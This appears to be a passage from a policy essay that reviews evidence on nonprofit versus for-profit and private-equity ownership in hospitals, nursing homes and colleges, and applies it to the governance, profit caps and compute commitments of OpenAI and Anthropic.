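*Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* follows patients from 1998 to 2003 and reports similar death rates at both kinds of centre. The for-profit centres cleaned patients' blood more thoroughly, by a standard measure. But fewer of their patients were on the waiting list for a kidney transplant, and a centre loses dialysis income when a patient receives a transplant. This is consistent with for-profits giving worse care where nobody checks, though differences in patients' health could also explain the waiting-list difference.

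Nursing homes are perhaps the best test of contract failure, since many residents are too ill to complain or leave. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* summarises the largest body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 82 studies. Every statistically significant result favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three. Nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when nobody turns a bedridden patient. Nonprofits also did slightly better on physical restraint and official inspections, but chance could explain those differences. *Care Deficiencies and Super-Organization of American Nursing Homes in Hospital Referral Region*, a separate analysis of inspections, reports 12.2% fewer deficiencies at nonprofits.

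Results outside the United States are more mixed. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, an Australian study, found that residents of for-profit homes in cities had a 13% higher risk of death but did not go to emergency departments more often. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* reports no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes in Sweden. *Factors associated with pressure ulcer and dehydration in long-term care settings* found that pressure ulcers were more common in nonprofit homes than in for-profit ones in Ontario.

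*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* compares 10,168 homes on six kinds of quality within five price bands. For-profit homes scored lower in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but the significant differences were mainly among cheaper homes, with none in the most expensive band. This fits poorly with the prediction that nonprofits differ most from for-profits when they have money to spare. One possible reason is that residents who pay more, or their families, are better at checking what they get. The differences were small, and price and ownership together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality.

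### How patients and owners choose each other

Nobody assigns patients to hospitals at random. A healthy patient may travel to a hospital with private rooms, while an ambulance takes a dying one to the nearest emergency department. Owners also choose where to operate, so a for-profit chain can open in a rich suburb, where patients would have done well in any hospital, or buy a hospital that was already in trouble.

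Differences between patients can make one type of hospital look safer than another. *Patient outcomes, efficiency, and adverse events for elective hip and knee replacement* compares private and National Health Service hospitals in England, so it does not test nonprofit status, but the same problem applies. With ordinary adjustments for patients' known conditions, private hospitals had fewer deaths and emergency readmissions. Nearly all the differences disappeared when the study used distance to remove the effect of patients' choices, because private hospitals had looked safer by treating simpler cases.

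People tend to use a nearby hospital, so those who live close to a private hospital are more likely to be treated in one. If where people live is unrelated to how ill they are, those living nearer to the private hospital should be about as healthy as those living nearer to the public one, and any difference in their death rates must come from the hospitals. Suppose that living near the private hospital raises the share of patients who use it by 20 percentage points and raises the group's death rate by 0.2 points. The private hospital must then add about one percentage point (0.2 points divided by 20%) to the risk of death for patients who went there because it was close. Economists call distance an instrument here. The method fails if, for example, private hospitals are mostly in neighbourhoods where people are healthier for reasons the researchers have not measured.

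To account for how owners choose hospitals, researchers can compare changes in quality rather than levels. They measure how much quality changed after a hospital was sold, then subtract the change over the same years at similar hospitals that were not sold. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the hospitals, such as an old building or a poor neighbourhood. It does not solve the problem if the buyer picked hospitals that were about to get worse anyway, so careful researchers also check that quality was changing at a similar rate in both groups before the sale.

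The choice of outcome measure can bias a comparison between hospitals. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that for-profit hospitals had slightly fewer deaths among heart attack patients during the first stay (6.26% against 6.53%), but more of their patients had to return within 30 days. A hospital can lower its death count by discharging or transferring patients early, so deaths within 30 days, wherever they happen, are a better measure.

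### Owners with a stronger reason to seek profit

Neither method can easily separate the effect of the nonprofit form from the effect of the kind of people who choose it. Private equity buyouts offer a different test. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and large loans, then usually try to sell them at a profit within three to seven years. Their managers commonly keep 20% of the gain. When such a firm buys a nursing home that was already for-profit, the home is as free to pay out profits as before, but its new owners have a much stronger reason to make them quickly.

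In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues compared 1,674 American nursing homes bought by private equity firms with other for-profit homes, using data on 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for short stays. They compared each home before and after its purchase, and used distance to account for patients choosing which home to go to. They found that going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death during the stay or the next 90 days by 11%. About one in six patients died in that period, so the increase is roughly 180 extra deaths per 10,000 patients.

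Without the distance method, the increase was only about 30 per 10,000. Gupta and colleagues explain that the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which hid most of the harm. The larger figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that distance is unrelated to health. They found no link between distance and observed risks, but could not test for unobserved ones. The effect also varied between patients, and a few seem to have benefited slightly.

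Other changes at the homes make the harm more plausible. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell mainly in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where patients were not paying for their own care. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that patients hardly respond to official quality ratings, so a home that cuts care may lose few customers.

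In hospitals, private equity has had less consistent effects. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, tracked 51 hospitals before and after private equity firms bought them, and matched them with 259 others of similar size and the same ownership type, region and teaching status. Falls, infections and other harms that patients acquired in hospital rose by 25.4% relative to the matched hospitals, from about 18 to 23 per 10,000 stays. Deaths within 30 days did not change.

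A later study by some of the same researchers did find more deaths in emergency departments after private equity acquisitions, 7 more per 10,000 visits on a base of 52, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. The acquired hospitals had cut spending on emergency department salaries by 18% relative to the others. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that they made similar cuts in intensive care, but deaths there did not change significantly. The hospitals also transferred more patients elsewhere, which may have shifted some of the harm to other hospitals or prevented it.

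Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Care or Profit?*, reviewed 12 studies of private equity in nursing homes and found more deaths and hospital admissions overall, although some aspects of care improved. An owner can also raise profits by avoiding patients who bring in less money. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that after private equity bought hospitals, their share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12%.

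The table puts the main estimates of extra deaths on the same scale. The time periods and patients differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Comparison | Source | Extra deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit against nonprofit hospitals, 1982–1995 | Devereaux and colleagues | About 18 within 30 days, at a base rate of 8.8% |
| For-profit against nonprofit hospitals, 2024 | McHugh and colleagues | 48 surgical and 113 medical, within 30 days |
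| For-profit against nonprofit dialysis centres | *Mortality at For-Profit Versus Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* | About 120 a year, at a base rate of 22% |
| Private equity against other for-profit nursing homes | Gupta and colleagues | About 180 during the stay and the next 90 days |
| Private equity against other hospitals, emergency departments | Miller | 7 per 10,000 visits |

In nursing homes at least, the difference between two kinds of for-profit owner seems to matter as much as the difference between for-profits and nonprofits. In terms of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, both kinds can keep every dollar they save, but a fund that plans to sell in five years has less of a reputation to protect. Debt may matter just as much, because a home that must pay interest each month has less to spend on nurses whatever its owners want. These studies can't fully separate the effect of debt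 from the effect of planning to sell.

### Nonprofits that behave like their rivals

The studies of deaths measure harm to a hospital's own patients, but a frontier AI developer's most serious risks fall on people who are not its customers. The closest parallel to protecting those people is care that a hospital provides at a loss, such as treating people who can't pay. Paying patients gain nothing from this care, so the hospital has to give up money for the sake of others.

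Eggleston and colleagues also reviewed 15 studies of unprofitable care. Studies that did not model competition between hospitals found that for-profits provided significantly less of it than nonprofits. Studies that did model competition, or that followed the same hospitals over time, found essentially no difference. Nonprofits may therefore appear more generous partly because of where they are located. The results also varied by state. For-profits in Florida provided clearly less unprofitable care than nonprofits, while those in California provided about as much or more.

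*Hospital Ownership and Financial Performance* (Shen, Eggleston and colleagues, 2005), an earlier review by the same team, found a similar pattern in studies of hospital costs and profits. Studies with weaker methods tended to show larger differences between nonprofits and for-profits. The review also noted that economic theory gives much stronger grounds for expecting hospitals to respond to their market than for expecting ownership to change their behaviour.

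*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Mark Duggan, 2000) tested how hospitals respond to financial incentives. In 1990 California began making extra payments to hospitals that treated many poor patients, which made some of those patients profitable. If nonprofits cared mainly about the poor, they should already have been treating them, and should have responded less to the payments than for-profits did. Both responded about equally, and took the most profitable of these patients away from public hospitals. The nonprofits mostly added the new money to their financial reserves, and Duggan found no sign that the health of the poor improved. The nonprofits obeyed the ban on paying out profits, but the ban did not make them spend the new money on the patients that money was meant for.

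For-profit hospitals did behave worse in a study of inflated bills. Medicare pays more for some diagnoses, so a hospital can earn more by recording a patient's pneumonia as a costlier kind of infection. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner found that the share of such patients given the best-paid code rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits and by 23 at for-profits between 1989 and 1996. But nonprofits used the code more where for-profits had a larger share of the market, which suggests that they learned from their rivals or felt pressure to keep up.

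Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols found the same pattern in the services hospitals offer. Their 2009 paper, *Hospital Ownership and Medical Services*, compares nonprofits in places with many for-profit hospitals to nonprofits in places with few. Where for-profits were common, nonprofits were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. Competition could explain this, since a nonprofit that loses profitable heart patients to a rival has less money for psychiatric emergencies. The difference could also come from where for-profits choose to open. If they prefer towns with little need for unprofitable services, nonprofits in those towns would offer fewer of them even if they ignored their rivals.

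### When ownership made a difference, and how to check it at AI developers

Ownership seems to have affected patients largely through staffing, which outsiders rarely see. The equivalents at an AI developer are the staff and computing power it gives to safety work and the time its testers get before a release. If OpenAI does no better than Google or Meta on these inputs, legal form probably doesn't affect safety through the most promising mechanism.

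The private equity studies suggest comparing a developer with itself over time. A developer that borrows heavily, gives its executives more shares or prepares to sell stock to the public has a stronger reason to seek quick profits, even if its charter stays the same. If safety testing shrinks after such changes, the stronger profit motive is the cause, and a nonprofit parent or a trust would help only by restraining that motive. If testing stays the same, that would be some evidence that the structure protects it.

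The hospital evidence is more discouraging for AI when competition is taken into account, because nonprofit hospitals looked most like for-profits where for-profits were common, and every close rival of OpenAI is investor-owned. To check for a similar effect in AI, one can look at whether a nonprofit-controlled developer shortens its delays or weakens its commitments soon after a rival releases a better model. But competition does not always make things worse. A study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that private equity increased nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it where homes had few rivals. Competition presumably helps when customers can see what they are getting and leave if they dislike it.

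For that reason, it matters whether customers punish a developer for safety failures. Nursing homes could cut care partly because few patients reacted to bad ratings. If businesses cancel their contracts after a developer conceals a dangerous incident, for-profit owners also have a reason to be careful, and nonprofit control should add little. If revenue keeps growing after such incidents, ownership could make more difference, but customers will not reward the more careful developer.

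With only five frontier developers to compare, we could detect an effect of nonprofit structure on safety only if it were large. Researchers needed thousands of hospitals to find a 2% difference in deaths between nonprofit and for-profit ones, and they still disagreed about whether it was real.

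## Nonprofit and for-profit colleges

Higher education also tests Hansmann's theory, because a student may need years to find out whether her course was good. By then she has spent the money and can't easily take the course again somewhere else.

In the United States, the government also provides much of the money. *The For-Profit Postsecondary School Sector* (Deming, Goldin and Katz, 2012) reports that for-profit colleges got about 74% of their revenue from federal student grants and loans in 2008–09. A college receives this money while the student is enrolled and keeps it even if she later can't repay her loan, which leaves her and the taxpayer with the loss. A college can therefore grow by recruiting well, even if it doesn't teach well. Thirteen large for-profit chains spent about 24% of their revenue on sales and marketing, and each new student cost them about $4,000 to recruit.

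### What happened to the students

Deming and colleagues used a survey that followed students for six years after they first enrolled in college in 2003–04. About 1,950 of the 16,680 students began at for-profit colleges. The researchers compared them with students at public and nonprofit colleges who had similar family incomes, schooling and other characteristics.

Students at for-profit colleges were almost 9 percentage points more likely than students elsewhere to finish a certificate, a vocational qualification that usually takes a year or less. A second method, which paired each student with the most similar one elsewhere, found an advantage of about 5 points, which could be due to chance. For-profit students were 12 to 19 points less likely to finish a bachelor's degree. That gap shrank to about 5 points when the comparison included only colleges that admit almost anyone.

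Six years after starting, for-profit students owed $2,200 to $4,100 more in federal loans than similar students elsewhere. Those who had left education were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be unemployed and earned $1,800 to $2,000 (8 to 9%) less a year. Part of the earnings gap came from people without jobs. Among those with jobs, the difference in earnings was small enough to be due to chance.

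These comparisons group public and nonprofit colleges together, so they can't isolate the effect of nonprofit status. Default rates are available separately for each type. Among borrowers due to start repaying in fiscal year 2008, 24.9% of those from for-profit colleges defaulted within three years, compared with 10.8% from public colleges and 7.6% from private nonprofits. These rates aren't adjusted for how poor the students were to begin with. When Deming and colleagues made that adjustment and looked only at colleges with open admission, the for-profit rate was still 8.7 percentage points higher than the rate at four-year public and nonprofit colleges.

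At the time, the government judged colleges by their loan default rate after two years, and could cut off federal aid if the rate was too high. At for-profits, the rate was 11.6% after two years and more than double that after three. Deming and colleagues suspect that some colleges worked to prevent defaults only during the two years that the government counted. That can't be the whole explanation, since the rate also nearly doubled at public and nonprofit colleges.

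### The defence of for-profit colleges

For-profit colleges take students whom other colleges often serve badly. In the survey, 29% of for-profit students were single parents, compared with 12% at community colleges, which are mostly public and offer two-year courses. Some for-profits provide child care, and many teach online or at hours that suit people with jobs. They also expand quickly where employers are hiring. Their enrolment in health courses tripled between 2000 and 2009, while tight state budgets held back public colleges. On this view, for-profit students do worse because they have harder lives, and many would otherwise not have gone to college.

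In *Gainfully Employed?*, Cellini and Turner (2019) used better data to test the claim about harder lives. They had tax records for more than a million students, which showed earnings both before and after college. They matched each for-profit certificate student with a public college student of the same sex and a similar age, who had studied the same subject in the same area and had earned about as much beforehand. Then they compared how much each group's earnings changed, much as researchers did with hospitals before and after a sale. The result could still mislead if, for example, people who had recently lost a job were more likely to choose a for-profit.

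After college, the for-profit students were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a job than the public college students, and those with jobs earned 11% less. When people without jobs are counted as earning nothing, the earnings gap was about $2,100 a year. Tuition for a certificate was about $8,100 at for-profit colleges, compared with $720 at public colleges.

The focus on vocational courses does not explain the gap either. Cellini and Turner found that students at for-profit colleges had worse results in seven of the ten most popular subjects, and better results only in cosmetology. The gap was about twice as large at colleges with several campuses as at independent ones, although both kinds can pay out profits.

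To test whether these students would have been better off without college, Cellini and Turner compared some of the younger ones with people of the same age who apparently never went. The for-profit students earned $356 a year more, which could be due to chance. Men gained about $1,350 and women gained nothing. After subtracting loan payments, they estimated that the average student ended up about $1,200 worse off over her lifetime. But they discounted her future earnings by 5% a year without discounting her future loan payments. Treating both the same way would bring the result close to zero, before counting any wages she gave up while studying. The average certificate seems to have wasted students' time without doing them serious financial harm.

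For-profit colleges may add fewer places than they appear to. Cellini and Turner cite their earlier work with Rajeev Darolia on for-profit colleges that the government penalised in the 1990s. As enrolment at those colleges fell, nearby public colleges gained about as many students. It seems most of these students could attend a cheaper college instead.

In *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (2016), Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent 10,492 fictitious résumés to employers in five large American cities and regions. They chose the college on each résumé at random so that differences between students would not distort the comparison. The table gives the share of résumés that led an employer to get in touch.

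| Kind of job | Public college | For-profit college | No qualification after high school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, bachelor's degree required | 8.5% | 6.3% if mainly online, 7.8% if local | Not tested |
| Health, no certificate required | 8.9% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Health, certificate required | 5.8% | 4.9% | Not tested |

Employers clearly preferred degrees from public colleges to those from big online for-profits, but chance could explain the small gap between public colleges and local for-profits. For health jobs that did not require a certificate, a for-profit certificate may have been no better than having none. For health jobs that did require one, the difference between public and for-profit colleges was small enough to be chance. About 70% of those jobs were for practical nurses and pharmacy technicians, who must pass a licensing exam. Deming and colleagues suggest that employers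 judge applicants by their college only when they have no better information about them.

The experiment measured employers' beliefs, which could be wrong. Employers may also think that for-profits attract weaker students rather than teach badly. The experiment is therefore less direct evidence against the defence than the tax records are, although both support the same conclusion.

### When the owners want profit more

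Both the tax study and the résumé experiment compare for-profits with public colleges. Public colleges have no owners to pay, but they also receive state subsidies, which could explain much of their advantage in price and perhaps in quality.

Private equity buyouts allow a before-and-after comparison without this problem. *When Investor Incentives and Consumer Interests Diverge* (Eaton, Howell and colleagues, 2020) studied 88 deals involving 994 colleges. After the buyouts, tuition and debt per student rose, while the colleges put fewer resources into education. Graduation rates, loan repayment and graduates' earnings fell. Colleges with private equity owners were also better at capturing government aid when student loan limits rose. Neither changes in the student body nor the firms' choice of which colleges to buy fully explained the results.

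As in nursing homes, quality fell when owners had a stronger reason to seek profit. College owners could also raise prices as quality fell, because much of the money came from the government. This supports Hansmann's account of why profit is dangerous where buyers can't judge quality, but it doesn't show that a college improves when it becomes a nonprofit.

### Colleges that are nonprofit mainly on paper

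Between January 2011 and August 2020, 59 for-profit colleges moved to nonprofit ownership, according to *IRS and Education Could Better Address Risks Associated with Some For-Profit College* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some wanted a legal status that fitted their mission. Others had practical reasons, because a nonprofit college pays less tax, can apply for more grants and tends to have a better reputation. It is also exempt from the rule that a for-profit college may get no more than 90% of its revenue from federal student aid.

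In about a third of these cases, people who had owned or run the for-profit college also had a role in the nonprofit. An owner might set up the nonprofit that bought her college, or stay on as president. This can help the college by keeping people who know how to run it, but it also lets the former owner profit in ways that don't look like dividends. She can have the nonprofit pay too much for the college, or have it sign contracts at inflated prices with another company she owns.

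Suppose a college is worth $50 million, and its owner controls a nonprofit that agrees to buy it for $80 million out of future tuition. The nonprofit never pays her a dividend, but she receives $30 million more than the college is worth, which the nonprofit could have spent on teaching.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, such deals raise d, the value to a manager of a dollar of surplus inside the nonprofit. If side deals let her keep 90 cents of each dollar, d rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the nonprofit's quality in the earlier example falls from 2 to about 1.1, barely above the for-profit's 1. Students who trust the nonprofit label would still pay the price of quality 2, so they would be worse off than at an honest for-profit, where the price would match the quality.

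Federal law forbids such payments to insiders, but two agencies are responsible for catching them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides whether the organisation is tax-exempt, and the Department of Education separately decides whether the college counts as a nonprofit for student aid. GAO examined 11 planned or completed purchases from insiders that applicants had disclosed to the IRS. In two, the IRS approved the application without key information, such as the price or an independent valuation, so its staff couldn't have known whether the nonprofit was paying too much.

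The Department of Education approved 35 of the 59 colleges as nonprofits and refused two. Nine were still waiting in August 2020, and 13 had closed before they got an answer. The department had begun to review applications more closely, but it did not check newly approved colleges for payments to insiders. GAO studied three cases in depth and found that two of the colleges had reported dealings with insiders in their financial statements, which could be a warning sign. The department agreed to develop procedures for monitoring these colleges.

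GAO did not audit any college, so it can't say how often insiders took money they shouldn't have. Campaigners are less cautious. The Century Foundation's *Dubious Conversions of For-Profit Colleges*, a commentary from a progressive think tank, stresses that the colleges with insiders received the vast majority of the whole group's federal aid and were in worse financial shape. Truthout's *Report Exposes For-Profit College Abuses in Converting to Non-Profits* describes a study of Everglades College by the researcher Robert Shireman, who compared what its operator, Arthur Keiser, promised the IRS with what happened afterwards. Truthout concludes that the promises seem to have been broken. Student Defense, a students' rights group, recommends in *Nonprofit Conversions and Student Success* that accreditors, whose approval colleges need to receive federal aid, also examine these deals.

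The nonprofit label protects students only if somebody checks where the money goes and keeps checking after the college becomes a nonprofit. A weakly enforced label may even do harm, because it exempts the college from rules written for for-profits.

### What carries over to AI developers

Of the problems seen at nonprofit colleges, insiders profiting from related businesses applies most directly to AI developers. If a director of the OpenAI Foundation owned part of a company that sold computing power to OpenAI, she could gain from faster growth without receiving a dividend from the Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would have to detect this, as the IRS and the Department of Education were supposed to do with colleges. They have only one such organisation at the frontier to watch, which should make the job easier, but its business dealings are far larger and harder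 to value than a college's.

The licensing result may also apply to AI developers. If outsiders could test AI models as reliably as an exam tests a pharmacy technician, customers and regulators would need to rely less on a developer's legal form. Existing tests for the most serious risks are much less reliable than that. A developer might also prepare for the test rather than make its model safer, much as colleges may have managed their default rates.

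A bigger difference is that bad colleges mostly harmed their own students, who could complain and warn others, while an AI model can harm outsiders, who can't punish its developer by leaving. After investigations into recruitment, fraud and loan defaults, enrolment at for-profit colleges fell, and two large chains, ITT Tech and Corinthian, closed. This took years and came too late for students who were already in debt.

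Colleges did harm one group of outsiders, the taxpayers who backed the loans. For-profits enrolled 12% of students in 2008–09 but accounted for 47% of defaults in the data that Deming, Goldin and Katz used. The government responded with rules that tied a college's federal aid to its former students' debts and earnings. It could write those rules because thousands of people default every year and officials can count them. An AI developer could take a small risk of a catastrophe for years without causing any harm that officials could count.

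## The need for money and computing power

A frontier AI developer has to pay for chips and researchers long before it knows what anyone will pay for the result, and a nonprofit can't raise that money by selling shares. Nonprofit hospitals and colleges largely avoid this problem because they can cover most of their costs with current income from patients and students. OpenAI ran into it within two years of its founding.

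### What donors promised and what they gave

In late 2015 OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk told them that amount would sound "hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not.

According to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), donors gave the nonprofit about $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and Microsoft and Google added at least $50 million each in computing credits and discounts. OpenAI published both accounts while Musk was suing it, so its version of his motives deserves some caution. But the cash was so far below $1 billion that small errors in the figure hardly matter.

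OpenAI's founders at first thought that progress would depend more on researchers' ideas than on large computers. In early 2017 they estimated how much computing power artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Fortune (2019) noted that United Way, which described itself as the world's largest privately funded nonprofit, was raising $4.6 billion a year. OpenAI's target for 2018 was $100 million, but it raised just under $50 million. Musk had suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman testified that this left the organisation running "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the 2026 trial.

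Many of OpenAI's rivals also got more for their money because they belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for server time, as Fortune explained. Costs then rose quickly. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which is nearly as much as the nonprofit had ever received in cash donations.

OpenAI needed this much capital because it wanted to train the most advanced models itself. It could have remained a nonprofit that studied smaller models or tested other companies' systems, but its founders wanted to compete with Google. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in 2019 that there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge" without a massive increase in computing power.

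### How the profit cap worked

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. The company raised a little over $100 million in its first round, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft's total commitment grew to about $13 billion over the next four years.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Later investors each negotiated their own cap, which OpenAI expected to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in just under four years, and an investment that grows more slowly than 20% a year never reaches it.

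TechCrunch gave an example when OpenAI announced its capped-profit structure. Someone who invests $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, can receive up to $1 billion. If her share of the profits comes to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit gets the other $500 million.

If an investor's returns are capped at $1 billion, the cap doesn't affect her until she reaches it. If releasing a model three months early would raise her returns from $50 million to $60 million, she would keep all of the extra $10 million, so she has as much reason to want the early release as an investor with no cap.

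A cap on an investor's returns can affect her choices before she reaches it if one option is a gamble. Suppose she cares only about her average return, and her returns are capped at $1 billion. A careful plan would earn her $900 million for certain, while a rushed launch has an even chance of earning $2 billion or nothing. Without the cap, the launch is worth $1 billion on average, so she prefers it. With the cap, she can receive at most $1 billion, so the launch is worth $500 million on average and she prefers the careful plan. A cap therefore weakens the incentive to risk everything for an enormous win, but not the incentive to increase sales this year.

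A lower cap on returns would have affected more decisions. TechCrunch suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have been enough to attract investors, though OpenAI had no product to show them at the time.

In March 2019 OpenAI said it was focusing exclusively on developing new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. By 2020, by its own later account, it had to show investors that the technology could bring in revenue before then, so it built its first product. OpenAI thus abandoned this plan within about a year because it needed capital, even though the nonprofit still controlled the company and the cap was still in place, a structure meant to keep investors' interests second. Selling a product is not unsafe in itself, and OpenAI says it learned a lot about safety from real users.

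### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

By December 2024 OpenAI wanted to raise more money than it had imagined needing, and wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its October 2025 restructuring replaced the stakes with capped returns with ordinary shares.

Altman gave another reason for removing the cap in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is weak because, if competition keeps profits down, investors will rarely reach the cap and lose little by accepting it. Investors wanted it removed, which suggests they thought they might reach it.

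The earliest investors may have been close to the cap of 100 times their investment. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If it was worth $3 billion in 2019, its value had risen 167-fold, and first-round investors would have passed the cap unless later share issues had shrunk their stakes by 40% or more. The restructuring may therefore have removed the cap just as it was about to change some investors' incentives.

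### What Anthropic and OpenAI now owe

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026, and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the offering and a simultaneous private share sale brought in about $117 billion more after costs.

The company has promised to spend far more than this. In October, Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

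Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total for computing capacity, even if it doesn't use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can mostly leave when they like.

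Several suppliers also own part of the company or finance it. The table combines figures from Sean and Zinner with Broadcom figures from *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Shares and further finance |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 13.4% of the shares; up to $10 billion more, subject to revenue targets and other conditions |
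| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 14.6% of the shares; up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Shares, including some from the November sale |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion for a five-year chip lease | About $1 billion of shares; up to $42 billion in loans towards the rent |

OpenAI's financial position is harder to assess because it has made no public filing of its own. Altman testified in 2026 that it had raised about $175 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft, which is also a major shareholder. These totals use each contract's maximum value, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published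 cancellation terms, so the amount it must pay could be much smaller.

Anthropic can pay these bills without rushing out its next model. Its cash and the proceeds of the share sale come to almost $250 billion, more than three times what falls due in the first year, and it has revenue as well. It could still pay if a three-month delay slowed its growth. A long pause would be much harder, because Anthropic took on its bills for 2028 and beyond expecting to be a far larger business by then. At a conference in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, so that it can pay even if demand disappoints. That margin could also cover the cost of delaying a model for safety reasons, unless Anthropic uses it up by ordering more chips.

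### How a supplier can influence a board it does not elect

Google and Amazon hold shares with no vote on general matters, and the suppliers who bought stock in November received the same kind. They can't remove a director or a trustee. But if the directors elected by Anthropic's trust held back a model for a year, revenue would grow more slowly and the minimum payments would still fall due. If revenue missed the targets in Google's agreement, Google could defer its remaining financing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the public version of the contract omits those targets, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic could delay a model before missing one. Zinner reports that the company has beaten the targets so far.

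A lender has more power when the borrower is short of cash. Broadcom's loans normally carry 9% interest, but those issued while Anthropic is in breach carry 13%, which adds about $400 million a year for every $10 billion borrowed at the higher rate. Some defaults would also make a large part of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the Broadcom loans to pay it. Even a director who cares only about safety would want to avoid default, since a bankrupt developer can't improve safety and its models might go to a less careful owner.

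Suppliers can also decide who gets scarce chips first and at what price. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's double role as supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest. Another supplier, Musk's SpaceX, is also a competitor because it owns xAI. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

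Broadcom also depends on Anthropic, which should be its largest computing customer in 2027, so pushing Anthropic into default would hurt Broadcom's business. A supplier that owns shares in a developer would also lose money if one of the developer's models caused a disaster. Zinner stresses that the existence of these contractual rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

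Open threats may be unnecessary, because directors who approve a contract know what a later delay will cost and can take that into account without hearing from Google. An independent board can therefore best protect its freedom before it signs, when it could refuse revenue targets or order less capacity. But ordering less could lose customers, who Amodei says go to competitors if Anthropic runs short.

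### Why a developer might race without wanting profit

Most accounts of the AI race attribute it to commercial pressure. Felstead (2025), for instance, argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers may neglect safety because they want to beat competitors and gain market share. But a developer that cared nothing for money could also neglect safety to beat its rivals if it thought they were more dangerous.

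Suppose developers A and B are both close to building an extremely powerful AI, and A wants only to avoid a catastrophe. A believes its own system has a 5% chance of causing one if it completes its safety tests, or 10% if it skips some to save time. It puts the chance at 30% for B's system, whatever B does. If both take the same approach, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one skips tests, that developer has an 80% chance of finishing first.

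| A's choice | B's choice | Chance that A is first | Risk of catastrophe, as A sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests | Full tests | 50% | 17.5% |
| Skips tests | Full tests | 80% | 14% |
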